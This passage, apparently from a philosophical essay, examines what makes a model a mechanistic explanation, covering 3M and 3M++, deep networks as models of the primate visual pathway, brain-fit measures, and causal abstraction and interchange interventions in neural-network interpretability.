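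A mechanist can reply that 3M applies to explanations of how a system works, whereas efficiency helps explain why it works that way rather than another. Chirimuuta anticipated this reply. Kaplan had claimed that *all* explanatory models in computational neuroscience are mechanistic, so he could not set efficiency explanations aside. Her objection succeeds against that claim, but it gives no reason to ignore the biological processes when the question is how a neuron's response falls. The same equation describes normalisation in a system that relies on inhibition and in one that relies on weakening synapses, but if a drug blocked inhibition, normalisation would fail in the first and might survive in the second.

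Efficiency explanations also need their own evidence. Researchers have proposed several benefits of normalisation, such as sharper tuning, easier discrimination between stimuli and the selection of a single strongest response. Showing that a computation would be useful in one of these ways doesn't show that the brain has it for that reason. Similarly, copying repeated sequences reduces a trained network's prediction errors, which may explain why training produces induction heads, but it doesn't identify which heads do the copying in a given network.

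Chirimuuta is warier of simplified models in her later book, *The Brain Abstracted*. She treats artificial neural networks as partial analogies for brains rather than literal representations of them, and calls the brain's complexity "an insurmountable obstacle" to a single general theory of how it produces cognition. *Why Does Simplification Rule Out Explanation?*, a commentary on the book, argues that this conclusion does not follow from the brain's complexity. The Hodgkin-Huxley model and the model of class I neurons support the commentary on this point, since each simplifies a very complex system and still explains something about it.

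### What can a circuit diagram leave out?

A good contrast is not enough to determine which details an explanation needs, as a study of Alzheimer's disease by Yu and colleagues (2017) shows. They represented each person's brain as a graph of 90 regions, with connections based on how closely the regions' activity was synchronised in five frequency bands. The best-connected regions in healthy brains, known as hubs, were the most disrupted in patients, and patients with less well-connected hubs had poorer cognitive scores. Krickel and colleagues argue that listing every connection in every patient would not improve the explanation, because the damage to the hubs is what matters.

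They may be right, since brains that differ in most of their connections can share this damage. But they acknowledge that the evidence is correlational. The loss of connections could be like the barometer, a sign of the decline rather than a cause. Researchers can learn what to look for by comparing patients with and without cognitive decline, but they need interventions to establish which differences matter.

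What a circuit diagram can omit also depends on the contrast being explained. Suppose the two-layer transformer that continues A B C A B with C scores C 9 points higher than D. The previous-token head and the induction head together contribute 8 points of that difference, and the other heads contribute 1. If the question is why the network predicts C rather than D, the diagram can omit the other heads, because the network would still predict C without them. If the question is why the difference is 9 rather than 8, the diagram must include the other heads, because they contribute the extra point. On a harder input, the previous-token and induction heads might contribute only 0.5 while the others subtract 1. The network would then predict D, and a diagram that omitted the other heads would wrongly imply C.

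An explanation can safely leave out details of the mechanism only if researchers precisely state the phenomenon it explains, including the range of inputs and how closely the circuit must match the network. They also need evidence that the omitted components make no difference to that phenomenon. Ablating these components one at a time isn't enough if some can compensate for others. Removing them all together is a better test, but it shows only whether the circuit can produce the behaviour alone. Researchers must also disable the circuit and check whether the rest of the network can still produce the behaviour. If it can, the explanation may have left out a backup mechanism.

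A circuit diagram can also leave out what happens inside each box. It can treat an attention head as a unit that copies a token, just as Hodgkin and Huxley treated a channel as a gate, provided the head behaves that way on the inputs in question. If nobody has checked, the diagram looks the same, but the box is a gap in a sketch.

Levy notes that anyone can, after the fact, redefine the phenomenon being explained. A researcher whose diagram fails on long prompts could say it was meant to explain only short ones, and one whose diagram gets the score wrong could claim to explain only the top prediction. Narrowing the phenomenon in this way makes the omissions look harmless. To prevent this, researchers should fix the contrast, the inputs and the acceptable error before they decide what to leave out, and then test the diagram on inputs they did not use to draw it.

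## Can a trained network pass as a mechanistic model of the brain?

3M leaves open how much of the behaviour a model must reproduce and which functions may link its variables to the mechanism. In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (preprint 2021, published 2024) address both problems with an extended requirement, 3M++. They ask whether deep neural networks built to classify photographs can explain how a monkey or a person recognises objects. Here the trained network is the model, and the brain is its target.

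3M++ keeps Kaplan and Craver's two clauses and adds two conditions:

- the model must run, which means that it takes new inputs of the kind the brain receives and produces the behaviour in question;
- the model must map onto a brain through the same class of mathematical conversions, or *transform class*, that maps one animal's brain onto another's.

### A model that runs

Cao and Yamins call a model that meets the first condition a *predictively adequate runnable abstraction*. It is an abstraction because it leaves out most of the biology, including ion channels and blood supply. A drug that slows a monkey's neurons would have no effect on an artificial network. The model can leave these details out as long as it can still do the task.

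This requirement rules out box-and-arrow diagrams, which can show that one visual area sends signals to the next but can't take a photograph and return the word "chair". A model that replaced each area with a single number would almost certainly fail too, because it would lose the differences between images. Cao and Yamins conclude that a model of object recognition needs many separate units within each area. The inputs must be new because a stored table of old images and answers would reproduce all the existing data.

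How closely the output must match depends on how finely researchers describe the capacity. Suppose a person and a network each classify 90 out of 100 images correctly but never misclassify the same image. Their accuracy is equal, yet on 20 images one is right and the other wrong. The network explains the capacity only if the capacity is overall accuracy rather than the pattern of successes and errors.

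Cao and Yamins suggest that running a model validates something like its Salmon-completeness, which requires an explanation to contain all and only the relevant factors. Running a model can show that it contains enough to produce the behaviour, but not that all its parts are relevant or have counterparts in the brain.

### From one animal to another

The second condition accounts for differences between individual monkeys' brains. Neuroscientists already need a rule for matching one monkey's neurons to another's when they compare the two, and Cao and Yamins propose using the same rule to match a network to a monkey.

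For higher visual areas, the usual rule is linear. Researchers show the same images to a source monkey and a target monkey, and try to reproduce each of the target's neurons as a weighted sum of the source's neurons in the same area:

t_i(x) = a_i1 s_1(x) + a_i2 s_2(x) + … + a_iM s_M(x)

Here x is an image, t_i(x) is the response of the target's neuron i, and s_1(x) to s_M(x) are the responses of the source's M neurons. The weights, written a, are the same for every image. For example, suppose one source neuron responds to three images with 4, 1 and 0, another responds with 0, 2 and 6, and a target neuron responds with 2, 1.5 and 3. Neither source neuron matches the target neuron, but half of one plus half of the other does. If a new image produces responses of 8 and 2 in the source, the target neuron should respond with 5, which the researchers can check. To test a network, they use the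 units of one of its layers in place of the source monkey's neurons.

The strictest alternative would pair each neuron with exactly one neuron in the other brain. Cao and Yamins think this may work in the retina, where the wiring is much the same in every member of a species. It almost certainly fails in higher areas, where experience shapes what neurons respond to. Brains also differ in how many neurons they have. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, cite estimates that one person's neocortex can have twice as many neurons as another's. Two healthy brains cannot meet this one-to-one rule, so it is too strict for comparing a network with a brain.

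At the other extreme, if researchers allowed any function as a mapping, a digital photograph would be a model of every visual area. Everything the visual system does with a briefly flashed image starts from the light that reaches the eye, so some very complicated function links the image's pixels to the responses of neurons at the far end of the system. The same loophole would also help the finger equation. Allowing only linear maps closes much of it, because the stages of visual processing are nonlinear and a weighted sum of early responses cannot in general reproduce late ones.

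The condition also rules out some working networks. In theory, a network with one enormous layer can approximate anything a network with many layers computes. But matching that single layer to a series of brain areas would require a very different kind of conversion from the one that matches two monkeys' brains.

Another reason Cao and Yamins choose linear maps is that, if a later area takes weighted sums of an earlier area's activity, an invertible linear map changes the neurons' responses but preserves every sum the later area could compute. The choice also has some empirical support, since linear maps show much more similarity between the same area in two monkeys than between two different areas in one monkey. But they treat the choice as provisional and expect it to be slightly too loose. For instance, a linear map can change the proportion of neurons that respond to faces, which is fairly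 stable across real brains.

### An edge filter and a single neuron

Cao and Yamins try out their criteria on several models. One that passes is the Gabor model of primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. Many neurons there respond to edges or stripes at a particular angle. The model represents each neuron by a filter, which in simplified form is:

g(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²)/2) cos(2πf(x cos θ + y sin θ))

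The position in the image is (x, y), θ sets the preferred angle, and f sets how closely the stripes are spaced. With θ = 0 and f = 0.5, the filter's value is 1 at the centre, 0 half a unit to the right and −0.61 one unit to the right. Light in a narrow upright strip therefore excites the model neuron, and light on either side inhibits it. Researchers multiply the image by filters like this at every position, then apply simple nonlinear steps such as setting negative results to zero. The model runs on any image, predicts the responses of many V1 neurons reasonably well, and may match those neurons one to one.

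This verdict is more generous than Kaplan and Craver's on the difference of Gaussians, the similar formula for retinal cells. The Gabor filter also goes directly from the image to V1 and leaves out the cells in between. It describes a V1 neuron's preference for upright edges but doesn't explain why the neuron has it. The filter works better as part of an account of how later areas use edges, because its units then correspond to real parts of the mechanism.

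One model of a single neuron is accurate but does not qualify as mechanistic. Neuroscientists have detailed simulations of the layer 5 pyramidal cell, a type of neuron in the cortex. These simulations divide the cell into compartments and apply equations like Hodgkin and Huxley's to each one. David Beniaguev and colleagues trained a seven-layer artificial network to imitate such a simulation. It accurately predicted the simulated cell's output, even for inputs it had not encountered in training.

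Cao and Yamins accept the compartment simulation as mechanistic but reject the seven-layer network, because the cell does not contain seven subsystems connected in series and the network's units do not correspond to molecules or pieces of membrane. The two models match only if we treat the whole cell as one box, and at that level there are no parts left to simulate. The original clause (a) would already exclude this network, but the case clearly shows that a model can run on new inputs, predict the cell's output well and still reveal nothing about its parts. It also shows that a network's type does not determine whether it is mechanistic, since Cao and Yamins accept other deep networks as mechanistic models of the visual system.

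### Networks and the visual pathway

Their main case is the ventral visual pathway, a chain of brain areas that helps monkeys and people recognise objects. Signals pass from V1 through V2 and V4 to inferior temporal (IT) cortex. V1 neurons respond to simple edges in small patches of the scene, while IT neurons respond to more complex patterns over larger regions. Researchers can easily tell from IT activity what kind of object an animal is looking at.

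Convolutional networks have a similar layout. Each layer applies the same small filters at every position in the image, followed by simple nonlinear steps, and passes the result to the next layer. Engineers typically train these networks to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Training adjusts the filters to improve the network's answers, without using brain recordings. Researchers use recordings only afterward, to fit the weights of the linear map.

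The best-known evidence comes from Yamins, Hong and colleagues' *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014). They recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 while two macaques looked at 5,760 images of objects such as chairs, faces and boats on unrelated backgrounds. They chose their four-layer network through an automated search for designs that performed well on a different set of synthetic objects. They fitted the linear map on some images and tested it on others.

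The network's top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. Its third layer predicted 51.7% of the variance in V4, more than the top or bottom layer did. Yamins and colleagues also tested a hypothetical model that is given every object's category. It predicted IT less well than the network did, so correct categorization alone does not explain the network's success.

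Later studies found a similar order. In *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* (2023), earlier layers of a convolutional network fitted V4 better and later layers fitted IT better. Other researchers have matched V1 to the first layers, which learn Gabor-like filters in training. Cao and Yamins conclude that such networks are the kind of model that meets 3M++, although the fit is still imperfect.

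### How good is the fit?

Cao and Yamins argue that explaining half the variance is a better result than it may sound, because a network should not have to predict a monkey better than another monkey can. They round the IT result to 50%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.70, and compare it with a correlation of about 0.8 between monkeys, for which their only source is a personal communication. After this adjustment, they report a correlation of 0.93 and an explained variance of 87%.

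These numbers are inconsistent. Dividing 0.70 by 0.80 gives 0.875, and squaring that gives 77%. The published figures would be right if the correlation between monkeys were 0.75, which someone might have rounded up to 0.8. Small changes in this one number matter a great deal:

| Correlation between monkeys | Adjusted correlation | Adjusted variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.93 | 87% |
| 0.80 | 0.875 | 77% |
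| 0.90 | 0.78 | 60% |
| 1.00 | 0.70 | 49% |

The table also shows that the network's score rises as the monkeys' ability to predict each other falls, so poor data can make the network look better than it is. If researchers record from only a few hundred neurons in the source monkey, they will probably underestimate how well its whole IT cortex could predict another monkey's. This problem doesn't affect the network, because they can read all its units. The original 48.5% already corrects for random variation between repeated showings of the same image, so it is the safer figure to quote until someone measures the differences between animals properly.

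### Does prediction show a shared mechanism?

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, argue that even a perfect prediction score would not show that a network works like the brain. A digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock, but the two work differently. Networks are especially prone to this problem because they often learn shortcuts. In one experiment, researchers added a pixel to each training photograph in a position that depended on the object's category. The networks learned to classify by the pixel and ignored the object, even when a person could barely see the pixel.

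A network that relies on a shortcut can still resemble the brain on standard measures. Dujmović and colleagues trained networks on photographs with patches of pixels that gave away the image's category, then measured whether the networks and macaque IT treated the same pairs of images as similar. With the patches in certain positions, these networks scored as well as networks trained on ordinary photographs. This measure does not use the linear maps that 3M++ requires, but Bowers and colleagues report unpublished work in which linear predictions also improved sharply when the images contained the patches.

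They also have practical complaints. At the time, Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by how well they predict brain activity and behaviour, based its IT scores on three monkeys and two very similar sets of images. One network ranked in the top ten on one V1 test, with a score of 0.783, but outside the top 110 on another, with a score of 0.245. Even untrained networks, which cannot recognise anything, often predict brain activity fairly well.

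Bowers and colleagues recommend controlled experiments that change one property of the images at a time. For example, researchers can give a picture of a cat the skin texture of an elephant. People generally call it a cat, whereas many networks classify it by its texture. Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) states the general principle that data support a claim only if the method could have revealed the claim to be false. An average score over thousands of ordinary photographs is a poor test of whether a network uses shape, because shape and texture usually go together.

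DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023) reply in *Let's move forward* that Bowers and colleagues criticize the leading models without producing alternatives, and that the critics' approach would divide vision science into separate models for each phenomenon. DiCarlo's group prefers to add new comparisons to the shared benchmark. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) similarly value deep networks as a general framework that can cover many psychological phenomena.

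The reply has some force. Bowers and colleagues name alternatives, including the theory that people recognise objects from the arrangement of simple parts, but these models cannot take photographs as input. They therefore fail the first condition of 3M++ if the capacity is recognising objects in photographs. However, the reply does not address the clock example, and a network that labels an image an elephant when people see a cat has also failed to reproduce the behaviour. By their own standard, Cao and Yamins must count the texture experiments against such a network, unless they restrict the capacity to ordinary photographs.

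### Recovering a known network

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested the method on a case where they knew the answer. They replaced the brain with an artificial network, the target, and tested whether the usual scores could identify its architecture. The six candidates included convolutional networks, a recurrent network (which feeds some of its output back into itself) and a transformer. In almost every case, the candidate with the right architecture had started training from different random weights than the target, so the two differed much as two monkeys of the same species do. Conditions were better than in any brain experiment, with no noise and 3,000 recorded units per layer.

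Linear regression picked the right architecture for most layers, but for some layers of ResNet18, a network with no recurrent connections, the recurrent network scored highest. A neuroscientist who trusted that score would have wrongly inferred that ResNet18 contained feedback. A second measure, which compares the pattern of similarity between images, always ranked the right architecture first, though sometimes by a small margin.

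The scores did worse on the broader question of whether the target uses convolution or a transformer's attention. Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three targets, excluding each target's exact architecture. The two groups' scores overlapped in almost every layer. Very different networks also achieve nearly the same scores on brain recordings from V2, V4 and IT, so the existing scores cannot establish that the visual system performs convolution. The method may improve, since more natural images and more recorded units made identification easier.

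In their most awkward result, AlexNet, an early convolutional network, predicted the brain about as well as it predicted another AlexNet that had started from different random weights. Applied strictly, the second condition of 3M++ would count the brain as another AlexNet. Nobody believes that, so the linear score must be flawed.

### Measuring the transform class

Thobani and colleagues, including Cao and Yamins, have since found a possible reason. They define the transform class as the smallest set of functions that maps responses between members of a population as accurately as possible, and they set out to measure it rather than assume it is linear. They began with AlexNets that differed only in their initial weights and the order of their training images.

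Linear maps between these networks worked only moderately well on the units' outputs, but very well on the sums that each unit computes before its nonlinear step. That step is the softplus function, ln(1 + eᶻ), which turns any sum z into a positive output. Suppose a target unit's sum is one source unit's sum minus another's. If the source sums are 1 and 3, the target's sum is −2, and the three outputs are 1.31, 3.05 and 0.13. Subtracting the second source output from the first gives −1.74 instead of 0.13. Undoing the softplus on both source outputs, subtracting, and then applying softplus again gives the correct 0.13.

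Thobani and colleagues call this three-step conversion the Zippering Transform. It predicted the outputs much better than linear maps did, and about as well as a flexible seven-layer network trained on a million response patterns. So part of AlexNet's poor score against its twin may come from using the wrong conversion.

They also measured specificity, which is high when a conversion makes the same area look alike across individuals and keeps different areas apart. If a is the average difference within an area and b is the average difference between areas, the score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two. Some invented numbers show why both extremes do badly:

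| Conversion | Difference within an area (a) | Difference between areas (b) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too strict | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.13 |
| About right | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| Too flexible | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.33 |

A very strict conversion makes even the same area in two individuals look different, while a very flexible one makes different areas look alike. In the simulated population, the Zippering Transform had higher specificity than both a method that matches individual units and the seven-layer network. An approximate version also gave the best predictions between mice, using recordings from 31 animals. Between people, linear maps did best, perhaps because brain scans are too coarse to show the effect of the nonlinear step. The measured class therefore depends partly on the instrument, and Thobani and colleagues have compared only a few candidates.

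Their second finding concerns the direction of prediction. Two monkeys' brains should predict each other, so a network and a brain should too. Most earlier studies, including the one from 2014, tested only whether the network predicts the brain. A network can still do well on that test if only 100 of its 1,000 units resemble anything in the brain, because the linear map can give the other 900 a weight of zero. In the reverse direction, those 900 units count against the network because nothing in the brain predicts them.

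Thobani and colleagues used human brain scans to compare networks whose training encouraged neighbouring units to respond alike, as neighbouring neurons do, with networks trained without this pressure. Linear maps from the networks to the brain barely distinguished them, but the reverse test, which maps from the brain to the networks, clearly favoured a moderate amount of pressure. So 3M++ can distinguish between models better than the usual scores suggest, provided that researchers apply it in full.

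### Do the layers match the areas?

The claim that successive layers correspond to successive brain areas needs separate evidence, and the results conflict. In *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* (2024), V4 usually matched a higher layer than V1 did. But the two areas matched the same layer in an untrained network and in networks trained on certain tasks, such as detecting edges. The architecture alone therefore does not guarantee this order, so finding it is more informative.

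Better performance does not guarantee a closer match to the brain, though. Yamins and colleagues had found that networks that recognised objects more accurately also predicted IT better. *Brain hierarchy score* (Nonaka, Majima and colleagues, 2021) measured how well the order of a network's layers matched the order of areas in the human brain. Across 29 networks, those that recognised images more accurately matched worse.

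Sexton and Love (2022), in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, object that all such comparisons treat each layer in isolation. Activity in a brain area can vary with a layer's activity without serving the same function. They therefore used a linear map to translate brain activity into a layer's activations, substituted the result for the layer's own activations, and ran the rest of the network. If V4 corresponds to a middle layer, V4 activity from a monkey looking at a car should make the network output "car".

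They tried this with two sets of human brain scans and one set of recordings from macaque neurons. Every area they tested, even V1 in the human data, worked best when they inserted its activity into a late layer. The standard method, applied to the same macaque recordings, still matched early areas with early layers and late areas with late ones, as usual.

Sexton and Love suggest that both results are right, because most activity in early areas reflects simple features of the image, but later areas also send information about the object back to them. The timing of the macaque recordings supports this. Overall activity in V4 first predicted later activity in IT, whereas information about the object first ran from IT to V4. The purely feedforward networks in Cao and Yamins's main case can't send information back to earlier layers.

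The insertion test comes closer to what 3M++ requires than separate fits do. Cao and Yamins require the network's steps to follow the brain's, so translating brain activity into a layer's activity and running the network forward from there should give the right result. But failure at an early layer is hard to interpret. A brain scan combines signals from many neurons, so the translated activity may lack the fine detail that an early layer needs. Sexton and Love answer that a claim of correspondence requires data good enough to drive the layer, and that their network tends to remove added noise rather than amplify it. Their answer puts the burden of proof on those who claim a correspondence, but it does not show that there is none. The success of V1 activity when inserted at a late layer is stronger evidence, because it shows that V1 contains information about the object, though not that the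 brain uses it there.

### Four questions in place of one

In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* (2025), Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, including Craver, call the title question "ill-posed". They offer five guidelines for asking better questions. The last concerns intelligibility, which Cao and Yamins leave to a companion paper.

The first guideline is to define explanation. Someone who requires an accurate description of the brain's causal structure will be harder to satisfy than someone who wants insight into how a system could recognise objects. Part of the dispute between Bowers and Cao and their respective colleagues is about what an explanation must provide, and further recordings would not resolve that part.

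Researchers should also specify what they want to explain. Colour vision, object recognition and the response of a single neuron are different phenomena, and a network may help explain one but not the others. The monkeys in the 2014 study saw each image for a tenth of a second, and Yamins and colleagues used only the neural activity between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the image appeared. A network that fits those data is a candidate explanation of rapid recognition, not of vision in general.

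The third guideline is to say which features of the model are supposed to be in the brain. Nobody thinks that V4 has as many neurons as a network's third layer has units, and few think that monkeys learn from a million labelled photographs. A modeller might attribute the sequence of stages to the brain but not the learning rule or the absence of feedback. Sexton and Love's experiment is then an objection to one attribution, the match between layers and areas. Han and colleagues' results are likewise a reason not to infer from a fit score that the brain uses convolution, but they leave open whether the brain builds its responses through a series of simple nonlinear steps.

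Finally, models are partial, so it makes more sense to ask how much explanatory information a model provides than whether it explains. Suzuki and Sugawara (2026) take this approach in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, applying the two conditions of 3M++ to current language models. They find that the models fall short as accounts of how people actually produce and understand language. A language model can still show that something is possible. If it learns a grammatical pattern without an innate constraint that a linguist considers indispensable, that is a reason to doubt that the constraint is necessary, regardless of how the human brain learns the pattern.

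## When the network itself is explained, what is mapped onto what?

In studies of the visual pathway, the trained network is the model and the brain is its target. In interpretability research, the network is the target, and the model is a circuit diagram or an algorithm proposed to explain how the network works.

| | Neuroscience | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Phenomenon | A monkey or person recognises objects | A network continues a repeated sequence |
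| Target | The brain | The trained network |
| Model | A trained network | A circuit diagram or algorithm |
| What the mapping links | Network units and neurons | Variables of the algorithm and activations of the network |

A network's success in modeling the brain is no evidence that a circuit diagram of the network is accurate, or vice versa. Suppose a network's middle layer predicts V4 perfectly, and a researcher publishes a diagram in which one unit of that layer detects cars by combining wheels with windows. If the unit really detects patches of road, the diagram is wrong, but the layer still predicts V4 just as well, because the fit depends on the unit's activations, not on how anyone interprets them. Conversely, an accurate diagram of an induction circuit would stay accurate even if no brain contained anything like an attention head.

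Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, likewise distinguish studying networks for their own sake from using them to learn about something else. They warn that a network may rely on computations quite unlike those that generated its training data, so a discovery about the network is at first only a hypothesis about the world.

### Is a network a mechanism?

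3M compares a model with a mechanism, so the target must have parts that cause things. A brain clearly has such parts, but a trained network looks more like a very long formula, and formulas don't cause anything.

Rabiza (2026) considers a version of this objection in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*. Strict mechanists want an explanation to specify every relevant part, including its physical structure. But the definition of a network does not specify the hardware, and ordinary computers run networks as operations on large tables of numbers. Except on some specialised chips, individual neurons have no corresponding physical objects.

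Rabiza gives two answers. The first is that a description of a network is a mechanism sketch, which deliberately omits the physical details. The second is that a network is a mechanism defined by the functions of its parts, much like a Turing machine, the imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The functions and organisation of the tape and the reading device explain what the machine computes, even if nobody builds it.

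Levy's distinction between a sketch and an abstraction strengthens the first answer. If the same weights produce the same prediction on two different chips, the chips' structure is irrelevant to why the network predicts C rather than D, and an explanation that omits it is not incomplete. Rabiza notes exceptions, such as a large language model that performs badly because it is running on a phone.

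The second answer helps less with 3M, because an unbuilt machine has no actual causal relations for clause (b) to match. The running network is a better target. When a researcher ablates an attention head, a computer writes different numbers into its memory, and different electrical states follow. So the head's output is a real physical state, even if it occupies different parts of memory on different runs.

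Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi face a similar difficulty in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They call interpretability a "strange science" because it uses the methods of natural science on objects that are both artificial and mathematical. On their definition, a mechanistic explanation of a network must be:

- *model-level*, meaning that it concerns the trained network alone and not the software around it;
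- *ontic*, meaning that it refers to real entities rather than convenient fictions;
- *causal-mechanistic*, meaning that it follows the process from input to output without gaps;
- *falsifiable*, meaning that evidence could show it to be wrong.

The second condition is hard to reconcile with the rest of their account. They describe ontic explanations as consisting of "real, physical entities", but they also call networks abstract rather than physical. These statements are compatible only if the explanation is about networks as they run.

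The first condition limits what a circuit can explain. A language model outputs probabilities for the next token, and circuit claims are about those probabilities. An AI agent also has software that picks a token, searches the web or calls other networks, so if the agent books the wrong flight, even a perfect account of the network may not explain why.

### Studying a network like an organism

Engineers choose a network's layers and training method, but not what each neuron will do. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) concludes that researchers should study complex networks as biologists study organisms. It recommends three strategies from the life sciences. *Decomposition* divides a capacity into simpler functions, *localisation* assigns each function to a part of the system, and *recomposition* rebuilds the capacity from what researchers have learned.

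Their main example is the curve-detecting circuit in InceptionV1, which spans five layers and has about 50,000 parameters. Olah's group sorted its neurons by the features they respond to and traced the weights between them. The group then tested a rival hypothesis, that the neurons recognise a few particular curved objects rather than curves in general. The neurons responded to artificial curves regardless of colour or fill, which counts against that hypothesis.

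Kästner and Crook regard rebuilding the circuit by hand as a severe test, one that a false hypothesis would probably have failed. The match between the hand-built and trained detectors shows that the proposed algorithm can detect curves. But a different algorithm could produce similar responses, just as a digital clock can show the same time as a mechanical one. The test is more persuasive here because the researchers had read the algorithm's structure from the trained weights rather than just inventing one that worked.

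How a network is organised can also explain failures that researchers wouldn't predict from ordinary testing. CLIP is a network trained to match images with the text that accompanies them online. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. Researchers could explain this error once they found neurons in CLIP that respond to both a thing and its written name. Highlighting the label as the important part of the image doesn't explain it.

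These strategies assume that researchers can find a suitable way to divide a network. Interpretability researchers often write as if there were one correct division, and they worry when their tools produce several. For example, a sparse autoencoder is an extra network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. With a longer list, one feature may split into several narrower ones.

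Williams and colleagues argue that this is a problem only if there is "One True Decomposition", and they see little reason to think there is one, since mechanisms in biology have no single correct level either. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and that judgment may depend on whether the researcher wants to control a network's outputs or detect deception.

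This is convincing when the decompositions fit inside one another, as ion channels fit inside neurons, but it doesn't settle a conflict between rival decompositions. If two diagrams predict different outputs after the same ablation, at least one is wrong about that ablation, whatever the researcher's purpose.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi are less pluralist. They think a network contains an ideal explanation of its own behaviour, in terms of its learned structure, and that a proposed explanation should match it step by step. They call this match *explanatory faithfulness*, in contrast to behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that the outputs match. But they accept that the best explanation for a given reader depends on how much precision that reader needs.

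### What full access doesn't provide

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, imagine neuroscientists who can record and change anything in a brain with unlimited precision. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued that these neuroscientists would still be far from explaining thought. Interpretability researchers already have nearly this much access to neural networks. They can also repeat any run exactly, and no hidden outside influence can mislead them in the way that air pressure can mislead someone into thinking the barometer causes storms.

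The difficulty is deciding which of the network's billions of numbers, or which combinations of them, to treat as parts. Exact interventions can also be hard to interpret. Hu and colleagues compare networks with zebra finches. Silencing one brain region stops a finch's song immediately, but after permanent damage to the same region the bird soon recovers, which suggests that the sudden silencing also disrupted other regions. In a network, later components can partly compensate for an ablated head, by an amount that varies with the input. In both cases the result depends on the rest of the system as well as on the part the researcher changed.

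Researchers can't try every input either. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens. A claim about how a network behaves on prompts in general therefore includes prompts that researchers haven't tested.

### Causal abstraction

Interpretability researchers have no agreed formal definition of a mechanistic description, as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* notes. The theory of causal abstraction offers one, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) use it in *Causal Abstraction* to put activation patching, circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders and several other methods into a common framework.

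The theory compares two causal models, which are sets of variables, each with a function that computes its value from other variables. One describes the network in full, with activations as its variables. The other is a much simpler algorithm. According to *Mechanistic?* (2024), mechanistic interpretability takes its name from the functions, which causal modellers call "mechanisms". Philosophers use that word for a whole organised system, so a causal modeller's mechanism is closer to one of the causal relations in clause (b).

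Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate the method with a network that adds three digits, a + b + c. Suppose a researcher thinks it uses this algorithm:

S = a + b

output = S + c

The researcher first proposes an *alignment map*, a rule that states which activations correspond to which variable of the algorithm. Suppose the map assigns S to one group of neurons. The test then has three steps:

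1. Run the network on (1, 2, 3). It outputs 6.
2. Run it on (4, 5, 6) and store the activations of the neurons assigned to S.
3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but insert the stored activations.

In the algorithm, the matching change sets S to 4 + 5 = 9 and leaves c at 3, so the output should be 12. This procedure, called an *interchange intervention*, is the same operation as activation patching, except that the algorithm predicts the exact output.

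Getting 12 here is weak evidence, because each digit of the second input is 3 larger than the corresponding digit of the first. The output would also be 12 if the neurons stored b + c or a + c. A second input of (4, 9, 5) separates these possibilities:

| What the neurons store | Output after inserting (4, 5, 6) | Output after inserting (4, 9, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 16 |
| b + c | 12 | 15 |
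| a + c | 12 | 11 |
| a only | 9 | 9 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 18 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

There are 1,000 possible inputs, so there are a million ordered pairs to test. If the network and the algorithm agree on all of them, and the activations assigned to c pass a similar test, the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard state the general condition as an equation, which with N for the network and A for the algorithm becomes:

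τ(Run(N_i)) = Run(A_ω(i))

On the left, we make an intervention i on the network, run it, and use τ to convert its activations into values of the algorithm's variables. On the right, we make the matching intervention ω(i) on the algorithm and run it. The two results must be the same.

This is a formal counterpart of 3M. The alignment map pairs each variable with something in the network, as clause (a) requires. Agreement under intervention shows that the algorithm's dependencies match causal relations in the network, as clause (b) requires. The algorithm also runs on new inputs, so it meets the first condition of 3M++. A circuit diagram can pass the same test only if it specifies what each box computes, because a label such as "processes the subject" is too vague to predict a particular output from after a swap.

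Researchers often train probes, small classifiers that read some quantity from a network's activations, but the test also shows why they can't rely on probes alone. A probe might find a + b in neurons that have no effect on the output. Those neurons would pass the top-down half of Craver's original test, as blood flow does. An interchange intervention would rule them out, because inserting new activations into them would leave the output at 6.

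The network may have connections that the algorithm's arrows don't show. For example, the algorithm has no arrow from c to S, but c may well influence the neurons assigned to S. The theory allows this as long as the rest of the network doesn't use that influence. Inserting activations from (1, 2, 9) tests whether it does, because S is still 3 and the output should stay at 6. A missing arrow therefore means only that any such connection makes no difference to the tested behaviour.

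### Interchange intervention accuracy

Trained networks rarely match a simple algorithm perfectly. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* describes interpretability research on large networks as a search for *approximate* causal abstractions. The usual measure is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = swaps after which network and algorithm give the same output ÷ all swaps tested

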